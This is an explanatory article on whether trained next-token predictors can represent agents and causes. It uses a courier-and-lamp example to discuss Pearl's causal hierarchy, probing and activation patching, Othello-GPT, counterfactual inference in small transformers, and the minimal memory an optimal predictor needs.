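# Can learned predictive models represent other agents, and what does modelling an agent require?

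## What does it mean for a predictor to model another agent?

In machine learning, a predictor is a system that has learned from data to assign probabilities to the next item of a sequence, given the items so far. The items can be words, chess moves or daily readings from a sensor. The language models behind chat programs such as ChatGPT began as predictors of text, and most text is written by people whose desires and beliefs shape what they write. A predictor that becomes very good at continuing such text may have learned some model of those people. Finding out whether it has, and what that would take, involves causal inference and complexity theory as much as experiments on neural networks. This question grew out of a wider dispute over whether a statistical learner can understand anything at all. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a 2022 survey in which researchers in language processing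 split almost 50-50 on that wider dispute.

### Predictors, agents and policies

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes a language model as just a conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$ over the next item. During training, the predictor takes in the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next item. The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the item that actually came next (about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1), and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it. The penalty has no term for causes, rules or people. To produce text, a program draws one item from the distribution, appends it and runs the predictor again on the longer sequence.

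Current language models are almost all transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann 2026, in *Understanding Large Language Models*). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier positions into each vector, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The last step computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The vectors in between are the network's activations, and researchers can read and overwrite all of them. Commercial chat models are trained further to follow instructions and match the preferences of human raters, so claims about what prediction alone can teach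 apply to them only in part.

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions in a way that goals and beliefs help to explain. Its policy is the rule that maps its history to its next action. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) write the policy as a probability distribution over the next action, given all past observations and actions. A predictor has the same form, since it also maps a history to probabilities. A perfect predictor of an agent's actions would compute the same function as the agent's policy, which is one reason forecasting an agent and modelling it are easy to confuse.

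A policy alone doesn't make an agent, since a vending machine also maps inputs to outputs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats agency as a matter of degree: a thermostat pursues a temperature, a chess engine plans many moves ahead towards checkmate, and a human being chooses and revises goals over decades. A model of an agent can also be very simple. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines it as any function that takes in part of the interaction history and predicts some property of the agent, such as its next action, its type of behaviour or its current goal. Fictitious play, a method from early game theory, meets this definition, though it only counts how often the other player has made each move.

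### What different models can answer about a courier

Suppose a courier visits one of two depots, A or B, each day to collect a parcel, but sometimes finds none. She switches depots after two empty visits since her last switch, even if she collected parcels in between. Depot A has a lamp that is often on when she is there. The predictor receives a daily log of which depot she visited, whether the lamp was on, and whether she found a parcel.

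A correlational model captures which events occur together in the data as collected. If the lamp is on this morning, the model can predict that the courier is probably at A. This prediction works well as long as nobody interferes with the lamp or the courier.

A causal model also predicts what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. If a clerk switched the lamp on by hand, this wouldn't affect whether the courier comes to A, because her rule doesn't use the lamp. The lamp and depot columns of the log don't show this, since they would look the same whether she came because she saw the light from the road or switched it on herself when she arrived. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) treats the difference between knowing what goes together and knowing what causes what as a dividing line in how people think about machine understanding.

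Forecasting her next depot takes memory. Suppose her visits on one stay at A run nothing, parcel, parcel, parcel, nothing, and on another they run parcel, parcel, parcel, nothing. The last four visits are identical, yet she goes to B after the five-visit stay and comes back to A after the four-visit stay. With enough parcels in the middle, any model that looks back over a fixed number of visits will make a wrong forecast.

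A state machine gets this right. It has an internal state that each new input updates and that determines the chances of the next output. For the courier, the state has to hold her current depot and whether this stay has already included an empty visit; the rest of the log is not needed to forecast where she goes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives the general condition for such a summary of the past, which is that forecasts from the summary alone must match forecasts from the entire history. A state machine can meet that condition and still not help with the clerk and his lamp, because a good summary for forecasting need not contain anything about interventions.

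In a later variant, the courier goes where she believes a parcel is. On Monday she sees a clerk put a parcel on the shelf at A. During the night a colleague moves it to B, and nobody tells her. On Tuesday she goes to A. A model that tracks only the parcel would predict that she goes to B. This set-up copies the false-belief task, which developmental psychologists use with young children. To predict where she goes on Tuesday, a model has to represent the parcel's location separately from her belief about it. It also has to represent her goal, because if she wanted to avoid a heavy parcel, the same belief would keep her away from A. *Math for AI safety* gives a similar example from engineering, in which a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination will leave a pizza on the highway even though its goal is correct.

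A state machine whose state records the depot where she last saw a parcel would also work for Tuesday, and its predictions would match the agent model's on any log of such days. The two models differ when she learns about the parcel in some new way, such as from a text message or a remark by another driver. In an agent model, only her belief has to change, and the new action follows from the belief and the goal together. The bare state machine needs another rule for each new source of news. Andreas uses a standard formal version of this picture, the belief–desire–intention model, in which beliefs about the world and desires about its future produce intentions, intentions lead to actions, and the results of the actions lead to new beliefs.

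### Forecasting, representing and simulating

When people say that a predictor "models" someone, they may mean that it predicts the person's behavior well, contains a representation of them, or runs a simulation of them. People often present evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

A very shallow system can make good forecasts. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a program that could predict every next tic-tac-toe board perfectly using a look-up table of move sequences. It seems unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Quanta Magazine reported a less artificial case from Harvard and MIT, in which a language model gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan without having learned a coherent map of the streets. When the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, the model's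 performance collapsed.

Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that we can never tell from behaviour alone whether a system uses a representation. For example, a driver with no map can reach a school from a new starting point by trying every road. Roadworks that close every route can stop a driver who has a perfect map.

A representation is an internal state of the predictor. Yetman proposes four conditions that together suffice for a state to be one: it carries information about some feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Because these conditions apply to a particular feature, a predictor of the courier might represent her current depot but none of her beliefs.

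Simulation means producing an agent's behaviour step by step by running a model of the agent. Suppose a predictor is asked where the courier will be in thirty days. If she was at A on 60% of the logged days, the predictor can directly forecast a 60% chance that she will be there. A simulation starts from her present state and, for each of the thirty days, draws "parcel" or "nothing" and applies her rule. A language model that writes the story of her month also produces it piece by piece, but it writes all text that way, so this is poor evidence that it is running a model of *her*. Andreas uses "agent simulation" more loosely, for any prediction made by inferring an author's likely intentions and applying them. Li and colleagues leave simulation out of their criteria. They think a testable standard for it would be extremely useful but don't offer one.

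### What counts as evidence for a representation

Researchers usually start with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. For the courier, they would run the predictor on thousands of logs, save the activations after each visit, and label each set by whether the stay had already included an empty visit. They would then fit a linear classifier to some of the logs and test it on the rest. If it labels those correctly, the activations contain the information. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may hold the information in a form the probe can't read.

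However, a probe can succeed without showing that the model has learned anything. The courier's current depot is the latest entry in the log, so finding it in the activations would not be evidence of learning. Li and colleagues therefore require that no equally simple function of the raw input can recover the same information. They doubt whether the maps of the world that probes have found in language models are learned, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. A probe can also do well by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard guard against this, a control task with random labels. It also explains that, even with a control task, a probe may read a feature that the model does not rely on.

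Researchers can use activation patching to test whether the network uses what the probe reads. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines the method as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a network that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run moves the answer towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change. In the courier example, researchers would take the two stays at A described above, which end in the same four visits, and copy the activations that the probe reads from the five-visit run into the four-visit run. If the network uses what the probe reads, the forecast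 should switch from A to B.

A patch can make a circuit seem more or less important than it is. The borrowed value may not fit its new context, or a second, redundant circuit may keep the output unchanged even though the first was contributing to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends repeating the test on families of prompts not used to design it, and patching unrelated states as a control.

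The finding also has to hold in new situations. Yetman recounts an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes worked well at first, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. They had apparently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the training sets but not in the negated statements. For the courier, a fair test would use stays with far more parcels between the two empty visits than any stay in the training logs.

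Othello-GPT comes close to meeting all the criteria, though it represents a board rather than an agent. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this network on transcripts of Othello games, with no information about the rules or the board. Yetman reports that at best 99.99% of its moves were legal, and that 99.98% were still legal after Li and colleagues retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe could read each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and that altering the activations to flip a square changed the predicted moves to match the new board. But late in the game, when almost every empty square is a legal move, the network often selects a move before it has computed the board. Li and colleagues say it also uses a variety of brittle heuristics. The board model therefore explains much, but not all, of the network's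 behaviour.

Andreas built a toy encyclopedia to study something more like an agent. One third of its authors believe one set of propositions, one third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes, without naming the author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network (an older design that carries a running memory from item to item) on 10,000 of these articles. On articles that the probe had not seen, a linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth proposition identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that type. The network had no labels for authors, but it came to represent them because knowing the author helps to predict the next proposition.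 These authors are very limited agents, though, because they have beliefs of a sort but no goals. The test articles also came from the same three types of author as the training articles.

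## Can a model trained only to predict learn causes?

The network that Andreas trained on a toy encyclopedia learned which beliefs go together. It didn't have to learn whether one belief depends on another. The articles don't show whether an author who was talked out of one proposition would drop the others too, because every author writes down what he already believes. People will often want a model of an agent to answer questions of this kind, since much of what they want to know about an agent is what it would do if something changed.

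### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. The lowest, association, covers what seeing one thing implies about another, as when a doctor infers a disease from a symptom. The second, intervention, covers what would happen if someone acted, such as whether a patient's headache would go away if they took an aspirin. The third, counterfactuals, covers how a past case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether a headache that went away after the patient took an aspirin would have gone away without it.

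In symbols, the three levels are $P(y \mid x)$, $P(y \mid do(x))$ and $P(y_x \mid x', y')$. The last is the probability that $Y$ would have been $y$ if $X$ had been $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ actually occurred. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, researchers can estimate the second from randomised trials or calculate it from a network of known causal links. For the third, they need the equations that determine each variable, or at least some properties of those equations.

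A set of such equations is a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a set of observed variables, a set of background variables with a probability distribution, and one function per observed variable that computes it from its direct causes and the background. Intervening on a variable replaces its function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. Switching on the courier's lamp therefore replaces whatever normally determines whether it is on, while seeing that it is on only picks out the days when it was on.

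### The lamp and the courier

We can return to the courier's log and keep only the lamp and depot columns. In this example, the lamp at A is lit on half the days and the courier is at A on half the days. On 80% of days, either the lamp is lit and she is at A, or it is off and she is at B.

| | Courier at A | Courier at B |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Lamp off | 0.1 | 0.4 |

On days when the lamp is on, the chance that she is at A is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. At least two mechanisms would produce this table.

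- **The lamp draws the courier.** A timer switches the lamp on at random for half the days. She sees it from the road and goes to A with probability 0.8 if it is lit and 0.2 if it is dark. If a clerk switches the lamp on by hand, the chance that she goes to A is 0.8.
- **The courier lights the lamp.** She picks a depot at random. If she is at A the lamp goes on with probability 0.8, and if she is at B somebody else lights it with probability 0.2. If the clerk switches the lamp on, this has no effect on where she goes, so the chance that she is at A is 0.5.

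A predictor would get the same loss under either mechanism, however many rows of this log it was trained on. It would learn the 0.8 for lit days but could not determine whether the clerk's lamp would give 0.8 or 0.5.

The log does narrow the answer a little. The lamp is already on for fifty of every hundred days, and the clerk's switching would change nothing on those. She is at A on forty of them and at B on ten. The log does not show what she would have done on the other fifty days if the lamp had been lit. So the chance that she is at A when the clerk lights the lamp must lie between 0.4 and 0.9. More rows would make these limits more exact but would not bring them closer together.

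An experiment would settle it, but only at the second level. Suppose the clerk sets the lamp by tossing a coin every morning, and the courier turns up at A half the time whether it is on or off. On average, then, the lamp has no effect. This result fits a courier who ignores the lamp, but it also fits one who heads for the light on half her days and avoids it on the other half. Yesterday the lamp was on and she was at A. Had it been off, the first courier would still have been at A, but the second would have been at B. The coin-toss experiment therefore can't show why she went to A yesterday.

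### What the causal hierarchy theorem does and doesn't rule out

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the courier's case is typical. For any structural causal model, there is another that generates exactly the same passive data but gives a different answer to some question about interventions. Experiments also leave some counterfactuals undetermined, with rare exceptions. If $X$ is a coin toss and $Y$ copies $X$, for instance, passive data and experiments together determine every counterfactual. But a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being such an exception. This result, the causal hierarchy theorem, means that answering a question at one level requires knowledge from that level or a higher one. More data from a lower level doesn't help, and neither does more computing power.

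A lack of correlation doesn't show that there is no causal effect, either. In one example, treatment and recovery are statistically independent, with all four combinations equally common. In one model that produces these data, the treatment does nothing, and giving it to everyone leaves the recovery rate at 1/2. In another, the same hidden factors affect both who gets the treatment and who recovers, and giving it to everyone raises the recovery rate to 3/4.

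Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reached a similar result with a different notion of rarity. They showed that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, a topological term for a negligibly small set.

Bareinboim and colleagues warn that their theorem, which applies "without assumptions", is not a general ban on causal inference, since much of the field consists of inferring causes from passive data plus some outside knowledge. If the clerk knows that a timer runs the lamp and that nothing else influences both the lamp and the courier, then 0.8 follows from the passive log. Weaker assumptions also help. A common one is faithfulness, the assumption that any independence in the data comes from a missing causal link and not from effects that happen to cancel exactly. Suppose the log also recorded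 rain, and rain and the lamp were unrelated overall but related on the days when the courier was at A. Given faithfulness and no hidden common causes, that pattern means that rain and the lamp both influence where she goes.

Pearl drew a much stronger conclusion about machine learning in a 2018 passage, which *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes at length. He argued that, whatever its training objective, a system that optimises some property of the observed data without reference to the world outside them is stuck at the level of association. This would follow from the theorem if predictors trained only on first-level data, but a text predictor's training data are not all first-level.

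### Passive data can describe experiments

A model can learn passively from data that isn't observational, because "passive" describes how the learner gets its data and "observational" describes how the data was produced. Lampinen and colleagues point out that reading a scientific paper instead of writing it doesn't make its results observational. The same applies to a language model trained on reports of experiments or accounts of someone debugging a program. Fiction also contains interventions. *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) quotes *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where Alice reasons about what will follow if the cake makes her larger or smaller, then eats it and grows.

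Adding a column to the courier's log that records whether the clerk switched the lamp on by hand would give the same benefit. The question about intervention then becomes an ordinary conditional probability, the chance that the courier is at A given that the lamp is on *and* the clerk lit it. Prediction training will push the network towards the right value, 0.8 or 0.5, because any other value would increase its loss on those rows. However, this works only if the clerk's reasons for using the switch are unrelated to where she is going. If he lights the lamp whenever he sees her van turn in, she will be at A in nearly every row where he lit it, and the network will learn a probability near 1, which is useless to anyone else who wants to attract her by lighting the lamp.

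In 2023 Lampinen and colleagues tested what a learner could learn about causes by imitating an expert experimenter. Each episode used a new random causal graph over five variables, A to E. The expert first intervened on each variable in turn to see what it affected. It was then cued to maximise one variable and chose the best intervention for doing so. During training the learner never acted and only learned to predict the expert's actions. In all the training graphs, D had no influence on E, direct or indirect. The researchers then let the learner act in graphs where D was the strongest influence on E and asked it to maximise E. Its reward was close to the best possible, and its choices matched the expert's strategy much better than they matched simpler rules, including two based on correlations.

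In a second version with ten variables, a cue showed the learner which five mattered. The learner experimented on only those five, even when it had never seen an expert test that combination. The team also gave a simpler text-based task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. In each episode, one feature of some objects (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the model had to find out which feature it was. After four worked examples covering two of the features, Chinchilla could solve episodes in which the third determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

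This is good evidence that passive training can teach a method for finding causes, but weaker evidence that it can teach the causes themselves, because the learner still had to experiment at test time and a follow-up showed that watching without intervening was not enough. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that the graphs were small and had no feedback loops.

### Counterfactuals about 59,049 small systems

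Butkus and Kriegeskorte took away the chance to experiment at test time. They built a family of systems with four variables each, in which every variable follows the rule

$$V_j = U_j + w_{jj} + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij} V_i .$$

Here $U_j$ is a little random noise, $w_{jj}$ is a constant, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from $V_i$ to $V_j$. Each of the ten $w$ values can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ different systems. Models that use weighted sums and bell-curve noise are called linear Gaussian.

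They then described these systems in a made-up language. Every string starts with a word for its type and a four-letter name for the system. A DATA string lists up to two interventions and the variables' noisy values. An INFERENCE string lists one or two observations and up to two interventions, then gives each variable's correct counterfactual mean and standard deviation.

Computing such an answer takes three steps. Suppose $V_1 = 1 + U_1$ and $V_2 = V_1 + U_2$, and we observe $V_1 = 1.0$ and $V_2 = 1.2$. First, we infer that the noise $U_2$ was 0.2. Second, we replace the rule for $V_1$ with the constant −2.0 and keep the same noise. Third, we recompute $V_2$, which gives −2.0 + 0.2 = −1.8. When the observations don't completely determine the noise, the answer is a distribution, which is why the strings also give a standard deviation.

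The network was a 12-layer transformer trained only to predict the next token. In each of 300 training passes, it received ten new DATA strings and ten new INFERENCE strings for almost every system. For the other 1,000 systems, chosen at random, it received only DATA strings, so a network that had just memorised answers would have no memorised answers for them. Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested the network on 10,000 counterfactual queries and compared it with a baseline that always gives the average answer.

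| Average error | Systems with both string types | Systems with DATA strings only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, network | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Mean, baseline | 2.340 | 2.237 |
| Standard deviation, network | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Standard deviation, baseline | 0.153 | 0.156 |

Numbers in the language have one decimal place, so an average error of 0.016 means that most answers were right to the last digit. The network did as well on the 1,000 held-out systems as on the rest. A query gives only the system's name, the observations and the interventions, so the network must have inferred each held-out system from its DATA strings during training and stored the result in its parameters. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it combined these stored systems with a general procedure for counterfactual inference learned from the other systems.

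They also looked for the stored systems inside the network. They trained linear probes to read each $w$ from the activations at the last letter of the name, then tested them on 1,000 systems not used to train them. In the first two layers, the probes were barely more accurate than chance (33%). By layer 6 they read $w_{11}$ almost perfectly, but for the other nine values, accuracy at the best layer was only 50% to 77%. The network's answers are too accurate for it to have stored these values so poorly, so it probably holds much of the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

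Butkus and Kriegeskorte then tested whether the network uses the information that the probes decode. In their worked example, they took a system with no link from $V_1$ to $V_2$ and adjusted the layer-3 activations until the probe decoded $w_{12}$ as 1 instead of 0. The network's answers changed to those that would be correct for a system with that link.

All of this is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The DATA strings contain labelled interventions, so the network had second-level data from the start. The theorem requires a further assumption to reach counterfactuals, and the training data supplied it through the form of the equations. In a system made only of weighted sums and added noise, anyone who knows the weights can work out the counterfactuals, and the INFERENCE strings for the other 58,049 systems gave the network examples of how to do this.

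The network also never had to work out which of two correlated variables causes the other, which is the hardest part of the lamp problem, because links always run from a lower-numbered variable to a higher-numbered one. In a thread about the study, Butkus (2025) says it is still an open question whether the result extends to more complex causal structures and to real language models.

### Causal structure in attention patterns

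Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, looked for causal structure in networks that had not been trained on causal questions. They used a version of Kenneth Li and colleagues' Othello network trained on about 132,000 real games, and a similar network trained on about 2.9 million chess games. Moves in these games can be represented in a causal graph because one move can make another possible. In one Othello opening, Black's first move flips a disc, which makes Black's second move possible, while White's reply would have been possible even without Black's first move.

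Rohekar and colleagues use an algebraic similarity between a linear causal model and a transformer's last attention layer. In a linear causal model with link strengths $G$ and background noise $U$, the variables are $X = (I - G)^{-1} U$, where the matrix $(I - G)^{-1}$ contains the total influence of each variable on every later one, along all paths. The attention layer's output is $Z = AV$, where the attention matrix $A$ contains the weight that each position gives to every earlier one. Rohekar and colleagues rescale $A$ and treat it as $(I - G)^{-1}$. From this they compute how strongly the moves in a game should correlate, test which pairs are independent when other moves are held fixed, and delete the links between independent pairs. They also compute a confidence score, which is higher when the tests clearly separate dependent from independent pairs.

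They tested the networks on random legal games, which look very different from games that people play to win. On these, the Othello network made a legal move 95% of the time on average, but only 88% after 15 moves. In both games, legal moves were more common when the confidence score was high. The gap in score between legal and illegal predictions was statistically significant for Othello sequences of 15 to 22 moves, whereas the gap in raw attention values alone was significant at only one length. Removing low-scoring attention heads (the parallel units within a layer) also did less damage than removing high-scoring ones.

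So the heads with clear structure matter for playing legally, but it is much less clear whether this structure is causal. Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge that attention captures associations, which support only the lowest level of inference, and that inferring causes from them requires assumptions such as faithfulness. Their main results also relate the confidence score to legal moves, and don't measure how often the recovered graph is correct. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, object that work of this kind conflates the causal mechanism inside the network, which determines how one token's activations affect another's, with the causal process in the world that produced the data.

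In Mohammadpour and Franke's experiment, a hidden coin toss decides whether a "parent" symbol is plus or minus, and each of two "child" symbols copies it with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. The three symbols appear in random order, so a symbol's position doesn't indicate its causal role. When the copying probability is 0.8, one plus child makes the odds 4 to 1 that the parent is plus, two plus children make them 16 to 1, and one of each leaves them even. They trained 45 tiny transformers, of 4,051 parameters each, leaving out the cases from one context in which both children came before the parent. On those cases the networks came fairly close to the correct odds, though not as close as on the cases they had trained on. Changing the networks' internal estimate of the parent shifted their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

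This clearly shows that a predictor can infer a common cause it hasn't yet seen. But a chain in which the first child influences the parent and the parent influences the second child would produce the same strings. The networks learned that the parent lies between the children, but their data contained no information about the direction of influence.

Two other recent studies disagree about how much causal structure one can recover from a trained predictor. Math and Lienhart (2026), in *Your autoregressive model already reveals the causal graph*, use pretrained next-event predictors to recover causal graphs from single long sequences, such as fault codes from a vehicle. They report beating the best alternative by more than 20 points on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, and claim to prove that reducing the training loss also reduces a bound on the error in the graph. Lade, Jasti and colleagues,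 in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure*, examine a similar method. In early experiments, a network trained only to predict the next step of a time series appeared to reveal which series drive which others, but they rejected this claim after testing it against control models of matched size. Even the original claim was about "Granger" causes, where one series helps to predict another. A lamp that comes on an hour before a courier arrives would count as a Granger cause of the arrival even if both follow a timetable.

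### The "causal parrots" objection

We can't tell what a language model does with causal information just from knowing that text contains it. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept in *Causal Parrots* that the theorem has what they call a loophole, but argue that language models use it only to recite causal claims from text. In their example, a scientist can measure altitude and temperature in many places and infer that height makes air colder. A language model can learn this conclusion from Wikipedia, and it will learn false claims from other texts in the same way.

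"Causal Parrots" conjectures that a language model gives the right causal answer only when that fact was in its training data and reciting it was the best way to lower the training loss. The paper formalises this with a "meta" causal model, whose passive data contain the answers to interventional questions about some other system. For example, the sentence "chocolate does not cause Nobel prizes" in an encyclopedia is a passive observation about text and an interventional fact about countries. The paper acknowledges that the full conjecture is close to impossible to test, since nobody can identify all the sources of the causal facts in the training data.

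Zečević and colleagues tested how well the models of the time did. On 20 questions about causal chains (if A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?), GPT-3 got 45% right and OPT, a model from Meta, got 20%. Always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got 100%. On 36 questions about everyday physics, GPT-4 got 92% and GPT-3 got 61%. Zečević and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had seen their questions, because an earlier version of the paper was already online. GPT-4's result on a small extra test is harder to explain this way, because the test used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", about which no encyclopedia has causal facts. GPT-4 answered all six of those questions correctly and GPT-3 answered none correctly.

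Even that success is limited, because a model can deduce that A causes C from two premises in the prompt without being able to find out what causes what.

The test with the 1,000 held-out systems is the best reply to the parrots argument. A network that could only recite its training data would have failed, because that data didn't contain the answers. The parrots argument therefore looks wrong about what next-token training can ever produce, though it may still be right about what language models usually do when someone asks them a causal question.

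Tests of large language models have trouble separating causal reasoning from recall. Most causal benchmarks score a single output, such as a yes or no, a predicted value or one link in a graph, and a model can often get these right from facts it has read. A stricter test would give the model a few experimental records from an invented system that nobody has written about, so it couldn't rely on recall. The model would write out the system's rules as a program, and the testers would run it on interventions that the records don't cover.

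### What the data have to contain

For a predictor to learn that lighting the clerk's lamp gives the courier a 0.8 probability of being at A, rather than 0.5, its data must include and identify days when somebody intervened to set the lamp. That person's reasons must either be unrelated to the courier's plans or be recorded in the log. If the data meet these conditions, the predictor doesn't need many examples. Over a hundred days when the clerk lit the lamp because of a coin toss, the courier would be at A on about eighty if the lamp draws her there and about fifty if it doesn't. Chance would rarely hide a difference that large.

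To answer questions about lamps and couriers that the log never covered, a learner also needs varied training data. The learners studied by Lampinen and colleagues and by Butkus and Kriegeskorte saw many systems that shared a common form, so they could apply what they learned from one to another. Counterfactual questions depend even more on learning from many systems, because experiments on a single system usually can't answer them unless the learner knows the form of that system's equations.

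The order in which the data present causes and effects also matters. A report may mention the lit lamp before or after it mentions where the courier was. *CausalNTP* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that neither putting causes first nor mixing the order is enough for plain next-token training to learn causal predictors, and that both choices hurt performance when the order at test time differs from the order in training. Plain training falls short because an ordinary predictor uses every clue in its context, including effects and unrelated items, while a causal predictor should use only the direct causes. The proposed remedy changes the training objective so that the network's prediction from the causal ordering becomes the target for its prediction from the other ordering.

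From data with no marked interventions, a predictor can recover parts of a causal graph if assumptions such as faithfulness hold, but it can't check those assumptions against the same data. Ordinary text describes many interventions and their results, but writers often leave out why someone acted, and many of their causal claims are false. A predictor trained on such text therefore learns a mixture of actual causal relations and people's beliefs about them.

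## What must a predictor remember, and do trained networks remember it?

A predictor of the courier can go wrong by losing track of an empty visit, even if nobody touches the lamp. Her log grows by a line a day, but most of those lines make no difference to where she will go next. Computational mechanics, a field that grew out of the study of prediction in chaotic systems, gives an exact answer to how much of the log a predictor has to keep.

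### The least that a perfect forecast needs

The answer starts from a rule about which differences to ignore. Two pasts, $h$ and $h'$, are equivalent if they give the same forecast of every future:

$$h \sim h' \iff \Pr(\text{future} \mid h) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid h')$$

"Every future" means every possible continuation of any length, not only the next item. A class of equivalent pasts is a predictive state. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) uses the field's term, "causal state", though such a state is not causal in Pearl's sense.

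To apply the rule to the courier, we ignore the lamp and assume that she finds a parcel on each visit with probability 3/4, whatever happened before. Her future then depends on which depot she visits next and whether she has already had an empty visit since arriving there. This gives four states, and each visit moves her between them as follows.

| State before the visit | She finds a parcel | She finds nothing |
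|---|---|---|
| At A, no empty visit yet | At A, none | At A, one |
| At A, one empty visit | At A, one | At B, none |
| At B, no empty visit yet | At B, none | At B, one |
| At B, one empty visit | At B, one | At A, none |

A predictor cannot merge any two of these states. The A states differ from the B states in where she will be tomorrow. In both A states she will be at A tomorrow, but the probabilities for the day after differ. She will be at B that day with probability 1/4 if she has one empty visit behind her, and will certainly still be at A if she has none.

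An optimal predictor must distinguish at least these four states. If its memory were the same after two pasts from different predictive states, it would make the same forecasts after both, and at least one would be wrong because the correct forecasts differ. A predictor that stores the whole log also forecasts perfectly, but it wastes nearly all of its storage. Statisticians call a summary that keeps everything relevant and nothing else a minimal sufficient statistic.

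A predictor can also update its predictive state without consulting the older log. If two pasts give the same forecast for every future, they still do after the same new item arrives, because the original forecasts already covered what could follow that item. The current state and the new item therefore determine the next state, which makes the table above a state machine. Researchers in computational mechanics call the smallest such machine the "ε-machine" of the process.

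Two bits of memory are enough to predict the courier, but no fixed window of recent visits is enough, because a long enough run of parcels will push her first empty visit out of the window. A longer window only makes this rarer. She finds ten parcels in a row about 6% of the time and twenty in a row about 0.3% of the time, so using a long window would add very little to a network's training loss.

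### When the log hides the state

Now suppose the log records only which depot she visited. An observer who knows her rule still can't see whether she has had an empty visit. His best strategy is to keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states, and update it with each new log entry.

She arrived at A on Monday and was there on Tuesday and Wednesday too. Given this, the chance that she had no empty visit before Wednesday's is 0.6, and the chance that she had one is 0.4. On Thursday she is at A again. To update these chances, the observer first works out the possible outcomes of Wednesday's visit.

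- She still has no empty visits: 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.
- She now has one: 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.45.
- She had her second and left for B: 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

Seeing her at A rules out the last case. Dividing the other two by their total, 0.9, gives a new belief of 0.5 and 0.5. The general rule, as Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write it, is

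$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}} .$$

Here $\eta$ is the old belief written as a row of probabilities, $x$ is the new item, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones that adds up the entries. Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the chance of moving from one hidden state to another while producing $x$. The denominator is the probability the observer gave $x$ before seeing it, which was 0.9 in this case.

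If she is at A on Friday too, the belief moves to about 0.43 and 0.57. After $n$ visits to A without a switch, the odds that she has had one empty visit rather than none are $n$ to 3, so the observer's belief changes with every further day of that stay and never repeats. Each belief also gives a different forecast. The chance that she leaves after the day's visit is 0.1 on Wednesday, 0.125 on Thursday and 0.143 on Friday, and it approaches 0.25 as the stay continues. The courier needs only four states to follow her rule, but an observer who predicts her from this log needs an unlimited number.

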